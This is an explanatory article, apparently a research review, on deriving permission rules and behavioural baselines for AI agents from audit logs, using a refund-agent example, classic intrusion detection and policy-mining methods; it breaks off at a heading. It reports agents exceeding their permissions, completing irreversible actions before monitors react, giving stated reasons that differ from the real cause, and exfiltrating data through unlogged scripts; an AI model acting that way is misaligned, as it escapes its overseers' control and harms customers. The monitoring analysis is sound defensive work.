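# Learning policies for AI agents from audit logs: what anomaly detection can and cannot infer about normal behaviour

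## Rules, logs and learned baselines

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is one request to outside software, such as reading a record or sending an email. Organisations that run agents can keep a trace of each run, meaning the ordered record from the task to the last action. They store the traces, together with related events, in an audit log so that someone can check the actions later. They also need a policy, which is a set of rules on which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. (Machine-learning researchers use "policy" for a mapping from states to actions, which is something else.)

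People can write an agent's policy by hand or learn it from the agent's log. A busy agent's log holds thousands of examples of what the agent does, so a system can learn which actions are usual, permit those, and flag departures. Security engineers have tried versions of this on human users and ordinary programs since the 1980s. But a log is only evidence about past behaviour. It can show that an action is frequent or new, or that a pattern changed last month, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may take the action.

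### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the shop's refund rules, issue a refund and send an email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, which opens the customer's record, then reads the rules on damaged goods, refunds $38 to the card used for the order, and emails a confirmation. The trace of this run contains the customer's message and the four tool calls in order, each with details such as the order number, the amount or the email address.

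The shop's audit log holds 10,000 such runs, with refunds from $5 to $480. The agent reads about 100 customer records a day, one per run, so the log covers a little over three months.

### Writing rules, mining them, scoring departures

The shop's manager can write rules from what she knows of the business: no refund above $500 without a person's approval, no refund more than 30 days after delivery, and emails only to the address on the order. These rules work before any log exists, and software can check each tool call against them before it goes through. However, the manager has to think of each case beforehand.

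Policy mining derives permission rules from logged behaviour. The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may open or change what. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) contrasts "top-down" work, which derives rules from an organisation's requirements or written policies, with "bottom-up" mining, which infers them from access logs or existing permission lists. (ABAC is attribute-based access control, whose rules refer to properties such as a user's department or a file's type.) A mining algorithm searches for a small, consistent set of rules that reproduces the recorded accesses. For the refund agent, it might return "may refund up to $480 to the card that paid for the order". The manager can read that rule and either accept it or raise the limit.

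Agents make it harder to mine access rules from logs. *VEPA* (2026), a paper on guardrail rules for language-model agents, traces this kind of mining to Xu and Stoller in 2014, and notes that overly permissive rules were already a central concern in 2018 for Cotrini and colleagues, who worked with sparse evidence. Those earlier methods used a fixed log, whereas in *VEPA* the policy changes while the agent is in use, and a language model has to abstract candidate rules from traces written in ordinary language. A candidate is then added only if it passes deterministic checks.

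*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) also limits the language model's role. The researchers first gave a model raw access logs and asked for rules, but it could not build a consistent policy from so many separate facts. Results were better when a conventional mining algorithm found the rules and the model only wrote the code to read the log and summarised the outcome. The researchers also tried merging repeated entries (same kind of user, same kind of resource, same operation) into one. This shortens the log but discards the counts, so an access that happened once looks the same as one that happened nine thousand times.

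Anomaly scoring can use the counts. It learns a baseline, a model of the agent's usual behaviour, from a chosen period of the log, then scores each new run by how far it departs from that baseline. Behaviour that scores as unusual is called an anomaly. A $4,000 refund would score very high. So would reading 900 customer records on one Tuesday, even though a rule about single look-ups would allow each one. The main attraction of the method is that it can detect patterns nobody thought to forbid.

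Somebody still has to choose the score at which the system alerts a person, blocks the call or passes it to a supervisory agent (a model-based system that reviews another agent's actions). The score may also come too late. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Of these, 37% did well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm, so their logs serve mainly for investigation afterwards. Another 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react, which in the shop's case would mean the money had already left.

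### Usual or unusual, permitted or forbidden

A violation is behaviour that the organisation does not permit. The refund agent's behaviour can be only a violation, only an anomaly, both or neither.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent refunds $38 for a cracked kettle. | The agent refunds orders after the 30-day limit, as it did in 800 of the 10,000 logged runs. |
| **Unusual** | The agent refunds $495 for a broken espresso machine, more than any refund in the log but under the $500 limit. | The agent reads 4,000 customer records in an afternoon and emails them to an outside address. |

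A detector with a baseline from this log should correctly flag the mass email. It may also flag the espresso machine, which would take up a reviewer's time and make the customer wait. The late refunds will probably pass because, with 800 examples in the log, they look normal. A policy miner could do worse by writing a rule that allows them.

Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* quotes a healthcare security leader on authorised users who might open the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Software that treats a long absence as suspicious will flag them when they return to do their jobs. Those users are human, but the same software would also flag an agent that runs only at the end of the tax year.

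*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The Alliance says agents often do this "as part of routine operations". The survey is reasonable evidence that forbidden behaviour can be usual, but poor evidence of how common this is. The 53% counts organisations, so it doesn't show how often any one agent overstepped, and Zenity, a company that sells AI security and governance, commissioned the study.

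The fact that software accepted an action also doesn't show that the action was permitted. The payment system accepted all 800 late refunds. Agents commonly work with somebody else's credentials. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes agents that log in, reach sensitive systems and act for a person under that person's permissions. The article covers a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix. At 95% of their companies, an agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the previous twelve months. The figure includes trivial incidents as well as serious ones, but it is consistent with the concern that valid credentials are weak evidence that the organisation wanted the action.

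### Learning normal behaviour before agents

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the basic scheme. Her system keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit record to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. The model does not depend on the type of computer or on knowing which weakness an intruder will exploit. Checking against a catalogue of known attacks, the other classic approach, misses any attack that is not in the catalogue. Denning's model instead assumes that an intruder behaves differently from the user whose profile the system holds.

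Profiles of people shift as their habits change. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) instead profiled programs that run with full privileges on Unix machines. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A system call is to a program roughly what a tool call is to an agent. Fink, Levitt and Ko had already written formal specifications of what such programs may do. Forrest's group used traces of normal runs rather than a specification, so the choice between written and learned rules is at least thirty years old.

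Their method is simple enough to do on paper. Slide a short window along a normal trace and note which calls follow which, at a distance of one, two or three places. The paper's small example has eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

If the fourth call is changed from "mmap" to "open", four pairs in the new trace fail to match the notes. One is an "open" directly after another "open", which never occurs in the normal trace. A trace of L calls with a look-ahead of k places has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs that could fail. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the trace scores 4/18, or 22%.

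The main experiments used sendmail, a mail program with varied behaviour and several known security holes. The researchers composed 112 test messages to cover normal variations, such as long, short, forwarded and bounced messages. At the level of system calls, the set of normal patterns was small and stable. The messages produced over 1.5 million calls, but with a window of six calls the baseline needed only about 1,500 entries. In the plotted run, virtually no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

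They then ran attacks at the same window size. A script that makes sendmail append a message to a protected file produced 4.1% mismatches, four runs of a buffer overflow attack produced between 1.5% and 4.2%, and an attack through an old mail alias called "decode" produced only 0.3%. The group also set up a forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes send the same message back and forth. Such a loop is not malicious, although it can slow the machines down, and it produced 1.8% mismatches, about six times the rate of the decode attack. The percentage measured distance from normal behaviour, so a higher percentage did not always mean greater danger.

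Forrest and colleagues called the results preliminary. They had not set a threshold for raising an alarm and had not yet studied sendmail on a mail server in regular use. They also listed what the method would probably miss, including an intruder who uses somebody else's account and any attack that leaves the sequence of calls normal. The method ignored the values that a program passes with each call. Applied unchanged to the shop, it would treat a $38 refund and a $4,000 refund as the same event.

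The researchers expected stable sequences in programs like sendmail because most programs have static code, with system calls at fixed places. In an agent, the model chooses each call based on the task and what it has read so far. A refund agent with four tools may still be about as regular as sendmail. The assumption of stable sequences seems much less likely to hold for an assistant that can search the web, write code and read a company's files, and only measurement can show whether it does.

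### Why companies want baselines for agents now

In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey on behavioural monitoring. According to IT Brew, it covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Of the respondents, 43% said their organisations would invest most in monitoring AI agents over the next two years, and 14% chose connections between applications, the next most common answer. But Abnormal AI reports that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents.

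*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) describes the 46% as security professionals who are unable to establish safe baselines, which slightly overstates the respondents' answer. IT Brew reports that 43.6% found normal agent behaviour difficult to define, a figure that may come from a separate question about obstacles.

However, Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at agent baselines, which leaves rather few in the middle. Respondents may have interpreted "baseline" differently. When asked about behavioural baselining in general, 87% said it was mostly or comprehensively in operation. Much of that confidence may concern people, since 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for agents.

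Abnormal AI sells this kind of monitoring. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) describes a product, launched in July, that sets a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent and flags deviations. In September the company announced another that watches agents for unexpected or risky activity, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026). The company therefore benefits from a finding that half the market lacks agent baselines. The answers are also self-assessments, and nobody tested the respondents' systems. These answers are fairly good evidence that security teams want baselines for agents, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such baselines catch bad behaviour.

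Practitioners' explanations of the difficulty are more useful than the percentages. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents and that current detection tools tend to focus on human behaviour. A security chief at a software company gave Help Net Security the example of AI activity that lasts thirty seconds on a virtual machine. His team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. Even if the team identifies the agent, a log entry showing that it opened a file doesn't show why. To judge that, an investigator may need to know the agent's task and whose permissions it used.

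## What an agent's audit log records and leaves out

Months after the refund for the cracked kettle, a reviewer can check it only against what the shop's software recorded at the time. An entry that gives only the outcome, such as "request resolved", would not help much, because it would be the same whether the agent had read one customer record or 900. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests of agents, which typically report only a pass or a fail and so may hide dangerous actions that the agent took along the way.

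### From tool call to log entry

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a software package that produces a fuller record by putting a wrapper around the agent's methods, the pieces of code the agent can run. When the agent issues the kettle refund, the wrapper writes a "start" event with the method's name, the time and a summary of the arguments (details such as the amount). It then runs the original method. If the method succeeds, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If it fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on, so the agent behaves as it would without logging.

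AgentTrace can also log the exchange with the language model and the request that goes out to the payment service. All these records carry the same trace identifier, and each operation has its own span identifier, so an investigator can piece the run together. With one line per tool call, the kettle run might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Acting for | Tool | Arguments | Result | Permission in force |
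|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | refund-1 | customer 2291 | look up order | order 70418 | kettle, $38, delivered 6 days ago | the order in the request |
| 10:14:05 | refund-1 | customer 2291 | read refund rules | damaged goods | text of the rules | all refund rules |
| 10:14:11 | refund-1 | customer 2291 | issue refund | order 70418, $38, original card | accepted | up to $500, within 30 days of delivery |
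| 10:14:13 | refund-1 | customer 2291 | send email | address on order, confirmation | sent | address on the order only |

A reviewer can compare the delivery date in the first row with the 30-day limit in the third to confirm that the refund was in time. The same comparison would reveal the shop's 800 late refunds. If the result column held only "success", a late refund would look like this one. Each entry should also record the permission, because rules change. If the manager raised the limit from $300 to $500 in May, a $450 refund in April still broke the rule that applied then.

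A log entry that summarises an agent's action can leave out the details that matter. AlSayyad and colleagues give the number of arguments and the type of result as examples of what an entry may include. If an agent issued a refund, an entry with only those two facts would not show the amount.

In AgentTrace, a logging failure never stops the agent. This keeps the shop running, but a refund could go through without a record. For payments, the shop might prefer to let the agent pay only after the log entry is saved. AlSayyad and colleagues present a design but no experiments, so their claim of minimal overhead still needs to be tested.

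### Capture inside the agent and at the gateway

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Only 16 are mainly about producing logs, and the rest deal with organising or analysing them.

The survey sorts logging systems by where they observe the agent. Some follow a whole run and link its events, others record single calls to a model or tool, and others record messages between agents or between parts of a system. One product can do all three. For the refund agent, logging single calls would record the $38 and the card, but only a log of messages would show that the agent had first asked a fraud-checking agent for advice.

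These systems commonly record inputs, results, timings and the context of a run, but they record reasoning and permissions less often. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues name two systems that record reasoning and three that record information related to permissions. One of the three records the agent's identity and the path of the run so that software can check actions against a policy, but that may not amount to a record of the permission itself. The survey excludes industrial documentation, so it is good evidence about what researchers build but cannot show how often companies' own logs contain permissions.

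Most of the systems use instrumentation inside the agent's software, as AgentTrace does. This gives access to the prompt, the customer's message and the agent's current state, but it covers only the parts that somebody has instrumented. If the shop adds a fifth tool that runs short scripts, the log might show "run script, success" while the script sends customer data to an outside server.

A gateway, which traffic passes through on its way to outside services, could record that connection. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, works at a lower level. Its probes sit in the operating system and at the point where the computer encrypts its traffic, so they can record, from outside the agent's program, both its exchanges with the model and its effects on the machine.

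Records captured outside the agent usually provide less context. A gateway's log may show that data went to a server at 10:20 without showing which customer's request led to the transfer, and it omits traffic that took another route. Combining internal and external records would help, but Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that do so.

### Missing tasks and broken chains

Suppose the refund agent reads 60 customer records in ten minutes, when it normally reads about 100 in a day. If the manager asked it to contact everyone who bought a recalled kettle, the reads are probably fine. If it was handling one customer's refund, 59 of the reads have no obvious purpose. The tool calls could be identical in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know which task the agent was given. The usual behaviour of the person who set the task is a poor substitute for this information, because an agent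 may use a system that the person does not use directly, as Help Net Security notes.

Attribution also becomes harder when agents delegate work. If the refund agent passes the payment to a billing agent, the payment system's log shows only that the billing agent paid $38 with its own credentials. To find out whose request caused the payment, an investigator needs the chain from customer 2291 to the refund agent to the billing agent. Wang and colleagues point out that the log must preserve the relationship between the two ends as well as a record of what happened at each. If the billing agent serves five other agents at the same moment, an investigator matching entries by time can only guess which request led to which payment.

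An analyst may later be able to infer some of the missing information, such as the task or a permission, but the log should label these inferences as hypotheses about the run.

### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Some logs include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. AgentTrace saves this text when the output marks it, for instance with tags around the model's "thinking" or a separate field for a plan. Without such a marker, AgentTrace passes the output through without creating a separate reasoning entry.

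The saved text is reliable evidence that the model produced those words at that point in the run, but it is much less certain that the words describe what caused the action. AlSayyad and colleagues require a log record to be faithful to the agent's "internal and external behavior", but their software checks only that the record has the right format. A model could produce a reasonable explanation for an action that had a different cause, such as a hidden instruction in a customer's email.

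The agent's text is more useful when a reviewer can check it against other fields in the log. For example, if the agent wrote "delivered last week, so within the limit" but the look-up returned a delivery date 41 days earlier, the reviewer has found an error. The reviewer can't check a statement like "the customer seems honest" this way.

Watson, another system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs when the log contains none. This may help a programmer find a fault. But because the agent didn't write the reconstructed text, it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the agent's own text, which is already uncertain evidence.

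### Protecting the log, and a proposed format

AgentTrace writes to append-only files, which keeps it from accidentally overwriting earlier entries. But someone who has misused an agent may want to change its log, and if they control the computer, they might still be able to edit the file with another program.

In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes stronger protection. The document is an individually submitted Internet-Draft from April 2026. It is a working document, not a standard, and expires on 17 October 2026.

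Under AEBA, every event includes a digital signature, a sequence number and a hash of the agent's previous event. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. If an employee alters a logged refund from $480 to $48, the event no longer matches its signature or the hash in the next event. To hide the change, the employee would need the signing key to sign that event again and rebuild every later one. Deleting an event from the middle of the log would leave a gap in the sequence numbers.

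Deleting the most recent events is harder to detect. The remaining chain is still valid, and the gap appears only when a later event arrives with a number that is too high. A signed event can also be false. The draft allows either the agent or the software environment that runs it to sign events, and an intruder who controls the signer can sign a false one. Sharif accepts that someone with a stolen key could look just like the real agent, and relies on behavioural baselines to catch them.

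Logs may also contain names, payment details and the contents of documents, which creates a privacy problem. The draft requires systems to support erasure where the law demands it, and acknowledges that erasure can break part of the chain. It also recommends replacing personal details with codes where possible, so that there is less to erase.

AEBA's ten mandatory fields cover the agent, its environment, the time, the type of event and the links in the chain, plus a "payload" for details. No field is reserved for the user, the task or the permission in force. In Sharif's sample event, a payment, the payload records the tool, its arguments and the outcome "allowed", but not the rule that allowed it. A company could add the missing details to the payload, but another company that received the log could not count on finding them there.

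The draft has a category for deployment events, such as the release of a new model version. If a refund agent started behaving differently, these records would help an analyst see that someone had updated it the night before.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. The high-risk categories probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not a shop's refund agent.

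The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specify fields for other high-risk systems, so it does not expressly require their logs to record an agent's task or permission. AESIA, the Spanish agency for AI supervision, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping while common European standards are pending.

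These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the duties were delayed because technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

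Once the duties apply, companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short to learn what is normal, because the log of an agent that runs only at the end of the tax year could contain no earlier run.

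### Turning a trace into numbers

Many detectors compare numbers, so software first converts each trace into measurements of the run, called features. The simplest features are counts, such as the number of calls to each tool. In the kettle run, the agent calls each of the four tools once, so the counts are (1, 1, 1, 1). A run in which the agent issues the refund first and reads the rules afterwards has the same counts, because they don't record order.

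Transitions between tools preserve some of the order. Four tools allow 4 × 4 = 16 possible transitions, counting a tool that follows itself, and a run of L calls contains L − 1 of them. The kettle run has three. But different runs can still share the same transitions:

- look up, refund, look up, email, look up
- look up, email, look up, refund, look up

Both runs contain the same four transitions, once each, but in the second the agent confirms the refund before making it. Longer windows would distinguish the runs, but they allow many more possible sequences. With four tools there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six calls, and with 40 tools there are about four billion, most of which would never appear in the log.

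Data volumes, such as records read or dollars refunded, show whether an agent read one customer record or 900, but not whose records they were or whether a $38 refund went to the right card. AEBA's baseline includes a measure of how concentrated payments are among recipients. The draft suggests the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each recipient's share of the payments. Ten equal refunds to ten cards give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If six of the ten go to one card and the others to four different cards, the index rises to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. It would rise by the same amount whether the six refunds went to a thief or to a customer who had returned six lamps.

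Timing features include the gaps between calls, the number of events per minute and the hours at which the agent works. A slow payment service can change them even if the agent does nothing different. Averaging over a long period can also hide a short burst of activity. Sharif describes a hypothetical shopping agent that normally produces eight events a minute. An attacker makes it attempt 15 payments in 30 seconds, a rate of 30 a minute. If the agent works normally for the rest of the hour, its hourly average rises only from 8 to about 8.2 events a minute.

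Software can represent text as an embedding, a list of numbers from a model that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. Embeddings can group "my kettle is cracked" with "the jug arrived broken", which a count of words would miss. But two emails that differ only in an account number may have almost the same embedding, and a reviewer cannot easily tell what any one number in an embedding measures.

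Researchers usually combine several kinds of feature, but Wang and colleagues warn that if an early step removes the decisive part of a trace, later analysis cannot recover it. The shop should therefore keep the original traces as well as the features. If it stores only counts and later suspects that the agent sent refunds to the wrong cards, it will have no card numbers to check.

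## Turning logged behaviour into permission rules

Mined rules should cover the requests in the log and allow little else. A list of every logged request does both, but it blocks the agent as soon as the work changes slightly, so a policy miner has to extend the rules somewhat beyond the log. Deciding how far is hard because a log of permitted actions contains no examples of what the rules should refuse.

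### One log, three possible rules

Suppose the shop also runs an office assistant, an agent with four tools: read, search, summarise and email. The tools work on five kinds of data: orders, refund rules, product pages, delivery records and payroll. Of the 20 possible combinations of tool and data, last month's log contains eight. The assistant sent no emails and used no payroll data.

The shop could write a literal rule from this log that allows only the eight logged combinations. A moderate rule would let the assistant read, search and summarise everything except payroll, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. A wildcard rule would allow all 20.

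Next month the assistant needs ten combinations. Seven are already in the log. Two, including searching the delivery records, are new but fall within the moderate rule. Only the wildcard allows the last, which is emailing an order to a courier.

| Rule | Combinations allowed | Needed and allowed | Wrongly denied | Allowed but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
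| Wildcard | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three rules cover everything in last month's log, so the manager can't use the log to tell which is best. The manager couldn't fill in this table until the end of next month. The counts also treat all errors alike. A wrong denial might delay somebody by a few minutes, whereas one of the ten unneeded combinations that the wildcard permits is emailing payroll data. The assistant may also need something that the shop doesn't want to permit. If couriers should receive only an address, the moderate rule correctly blocked the email.

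For years, administrators have used tools that turn logged behaviour into permission rules. On Linux computers with SELinux, a security system that blocks whatever its policy doesn't allow, the program audit2allow reads the log of blocked actions and writes rules that would have allowed them. If one of those actions was an attack, the new rule lets it through next time, so an administrator has to check the output. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer reviews up to 90 days of activity in a cloud account and drafts a policy from the actions a user or program performed. Google Cloud has a tool that compares the permissions an account holds with those it has used and suggests removing the excess. The cloud tools mostly limit permissions to those the logs show in use, so they may leave out permissions for rare jobs.

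### Trading size against excess permissions

*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) treats a log as only a lower bound on people's permissions, because people rarely use all of them while the log is running. A mined policy must therefore be able to grant some accesses that the log doesn't contain, which the paper calls over-assignments. An under-assignment is a logged access that the policy would refuse.

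A rule in their system has up to four parts: conditions on the user, conditions on the resource, a list of operations, and links between user and resource, such as "the user teaches the course that this gradebook belongs to". The size of a rule is the number of elements in these parts, and an administrator can give each part a different weight. The score of a whole policy is

size + wₒ × (over-assignments ÷ number of users) + wᵤ × (share of log entries that the policy refuses)

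and lower scores are better. The two weights, wₒ and wᵤ, are again for the administrator to choose.

In the office assistant example, every size weight is 1 and the assistant is the only user. The eight literal rules each have one tool and one kind of data, so together they contain 16 elements. The moderate rule has three tools and four kinds of data, so it contains seven. The wildcard lists only the four tools, so it contains four. All three options allow everything in the log, so the last term is zero. With wₒ = 1, the literal rules score 16, the moderate rule 7 + 4 = 11, and the wildcard 4 + 12 = 16.

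The moderate rule has the lowest score when wₒ is between 0.375 and 2.25. Below that range the wildcard scores lowest, and above it the literal rules do. The same log can therefore lead to any of the three, depending on wₒ, the weight the administrator gives to unused permissions.

Finding the policy with the lowest score is difficult for large logs. The same researchers proved in an earlier paper on mining rules from access lists, *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013), that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. The 2014 algorithm therefore builds rules from individual log entries and keeps the good ones.

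Xu and Stoller demonstrate the algorithm on a log with three entries. A lecturer added a score to a course's gradebook, the same lecturer read a score in it, and a teaching assistant added a score to it. The algorithm starts from one entry, here the lecturer adding a score. It lists what connects the lecturer to the gradebook: both belong to the computer science department, and the lecturer teaches the course.

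It then builds two candidate rules. For one, it finds everybody who performed the same operation on the gradebook and has the same connections to it, which brings in the assistant. For the other, it collects everything the lecturer did there. In both rules it replaces particular values, such as the course number, with the connection itself. This gives:

- Faculty and students may add scores to gradebooks in their own department for courses they teach.
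- Faculty may add and read scores in gradebooks in their own department for courses they teach.

Next, the algorithm tries to merge these into one rule that lets faculty and students add and read scores. It rejects the merged rule because it would let the assistant read scores, which no assistant does in the log. Finally, it removes the conditions on job and department from the second candidate, which makes the first one redundant. The remaining rule lets anyone add and read scores in gradebooks for courses they teach.

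With all weights at 1, the policy has shrunk from 12 elements to four. It also lets the assistant read scores, although the algorithm rejected the merged rule for granting that permission. The extra permission is correct here because the mined rule is identical to the researchers' original rule. But if the university had wanted assistants to enter scores without reading them, the log could have contained the same three entries, and the algorithm would have returned the same rule.

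While building rules, the algorithm uses a second formula, in which higher values are better. This formula divides the number of newly covered log accesses by the size of the rule, then multiplies by 1 − w × (the share of the rule's permissions that the log doesn't contain). For the office assistant with w = 1, the moderate rule gets 8/7 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.76 and the wildcard gets 8/4 × (1 − 12/20) = 0.80. With every weight at 1, the wildcard therefore scores slightly better on this formula, even though the moderate rule has the better policy score.

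A log may also contain accesses that the old system should have refused. Xu and Stoller's algorithm treats rules of very low quality as noise, leaves them out of the policy, and reports the accesses they cover as suspect. Xu and Stoller recommend taking frequency into account, so that the policy refuses only permissions that people seldom use. Such a policy would probably still allow the refund agent's 800 late refunds, but it might refuse a legitimate task that came up only once.

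The algorithm ignores the order of the entries, so it could not learn that the refund agent must read the rules before it pays. An administrator can mark attributes that the algorithm may not remove from a rule. Xu and Stoller include this setting because an overly general rule may grant inappropriate permissions when new users or resources arrive. The shop could use it to keep the attribute for the kind of data in every rule, so that a rule about orders would not extend to bank details if the shop began to store them.

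Later miners also have to balance fit against size. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) reports results on logs of more than 30,000 records each. The mined policies were far smaller than a list of the logged accesses, in some scenarios by a factor of thousands. In about 75% of cases, they scored above 0.8 on a measure that combines correctness with conciseness. This combined score is useful for comparing algorithms, but a security team would also want to know whether a policy lost points for being too long or for allowing access it shouldn't have.

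### Sparse logs

Cotrini and colleagues designed their 2018 method, Rhapsody, for sparse logs, which contain only a small fraction of the requests that users could make. A rule learned from such a log can look well supported overall even if the log contains no evidence for some of the access it grants.

Suppose a candidate rule lets the office assistant read 100 files, and the log shows it reading 60 of them. A common measure, confidence, is the share of the requests a rule allows that appear in the log, here 60%. But the 100 files include 20 payroll files that the assistant never opened, which can't be seen from the 60% figure because it combines them with the other 80.

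Cotrini and colleagues designed a measure called reliability to expose this problem. A rule's reliability is the lowest confidence among all its narrower versions that still cover a minimum number of possible requests. If the minimum is 20, the narrower rule "may read payroll files" is included, and its confidence is 0 out of 20. The whole rule therefore has zero reliability, and Rhapsody rejects it. If the administrator sets the minimum at 25, the payroll files are too few to count by themselves, and the rule may pass.

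In a doctoral thesis that presents Rhapsody, Cotrini claims that it, unlike the other miners, is guaranteed to find exactly the rules that are significant (they cover enough requests), reliable enough, and succinct (they have no shorter equivalent). The guarantee is valuable because an administrator can tell why a rule is missing, but which rules qualify depends on the log and the chosen thresholds. If the assistant had opened all 20 payroll files by mistake, the rule would look more reliable.

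Rhapsody can also be slow. *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2019) notes that Rhapsody's running time is sensitive to the number of features. That could be a problem for agents, since a single tool call may have a dozen arguments as well as the user, the task and the time.

### Tuning how general a rule is

*Online Symbolic Learning of Policies for Explainable Security*, by Drozdov, Law and colleagues, presents OLAPH, a system that gives the administrator more direct control. OLAPH learns human-readable rules that describe normal requests and treats any request outside those rules as an anomaly, so it is both a policy miner and an anomaly detector.

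Their opening example has three network requests. The system allowed two of them, which came from the same computer, went to the same port on the same server and used the same method. These two differed only in their sending port. The system denied the third, which came from another computer. The shortest rule that covers the allowed requests is "allow everything from the first computer", which is too broad. The most literal policy lists both requests with all five attributes, so it would block an otherwise identical request from a new port. The researchers want a rule in between, which ignores the sending port and keeps the other four attributes.

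Programs that learn rules usually prefer the shortest ones, so OLAPH needs a score that favours a medium length. For a rule with n attributes, the score is

(n − L)²ᵏ + c, where L = (max + min) ÷ (2(g + 1)), rounded down

Here max and min are the numbers of attributes in the largest and smallest logged requests, and L is the ideal length. Raising g makes the ideal rule shorter and more general. Raising k increases the penalty for rules of any other length. The constant c is a fixed penalty added for each rule, which discourages long lists of rules. OLAPH chooses the policy with the lowest total.

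In the example, every request has five attributes. With g = 0.25, L is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4. With the values used in the experiments, k = 4 and c = 1, the four-attribute rule scores 0 + 1 = 1, the two literal rules score 2 each, or 4 together, and the one-attribute rule scores 3⁸ + 1 = 6,562.

However, the score depends only on how many attributes a rule has. In a rule for the refund agent, leaving out the refund amount would change the score as much as leaving out the hour of the day. A manager who reads the rule would notice that it has no limit on the amount, which is a good reason to prefer readable rules.

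In one test, OLAPH produced a policy equivalent to one Cisco's experts had supplied for an application. The researchers credit this to the generality settings. So a suitable setting existed, but an administrator without the experts' policy would still have to find it.

OLAPH was also tested as a detector on records from Cisco's servers. After learning from 1,000 normal records, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 1,846 others. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal record, and 0.5 is chance. But only five of the 1,846 records were anomalies, so ranking just one of them no better than chance would have lowered the AUROC by about 0.1. The labels also came from another commercial detector, so the test measures agreement with that product.

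The result depended on the training data resembling the test data. Training OLAPH on a slightly different kind of record from the same period lowered the AUROC to 0.58, and training it on a very different kind lowered it to 0.5. OLAPH can measure how far new requests are from the training data and schedule relearning when the distance leaves its usual range. With relearning, the AUROC in both cases was about 0.8.

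OLAPH waits until the unusual requests have begun to settle before it relearns, so that the new training data includes as many of them as possible. This makes sense if somebody has updated an application, but a persistent attack could look similar. It therefore matters that an administrator sees a comparison of the old and new policies and can refuse the new one. Three Cisco engineers, a very small sample, gave these comparisons an encouraging 4.7 out of 5 for helping them understand newly allowed behaviour.

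### Rules proposed by a language model

The rule miners described so far need log entries with well-defined attributes, which much of an agent's trace lacks. In 2026, several groups therefore used a language model to draft the rules. ActGov and VEPA then use a deterministic program to decide which rules to admit. Self-Evolving Defense uses language models both to draft the rules and to decide which to admit.

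Besides logs, these systems rely on tool specifications, known attacks, or labels that mark which decisions were wrong. This extra information is probably a large part of why they work, since a log alone doesn't show whether an action was right.

#### ActGov

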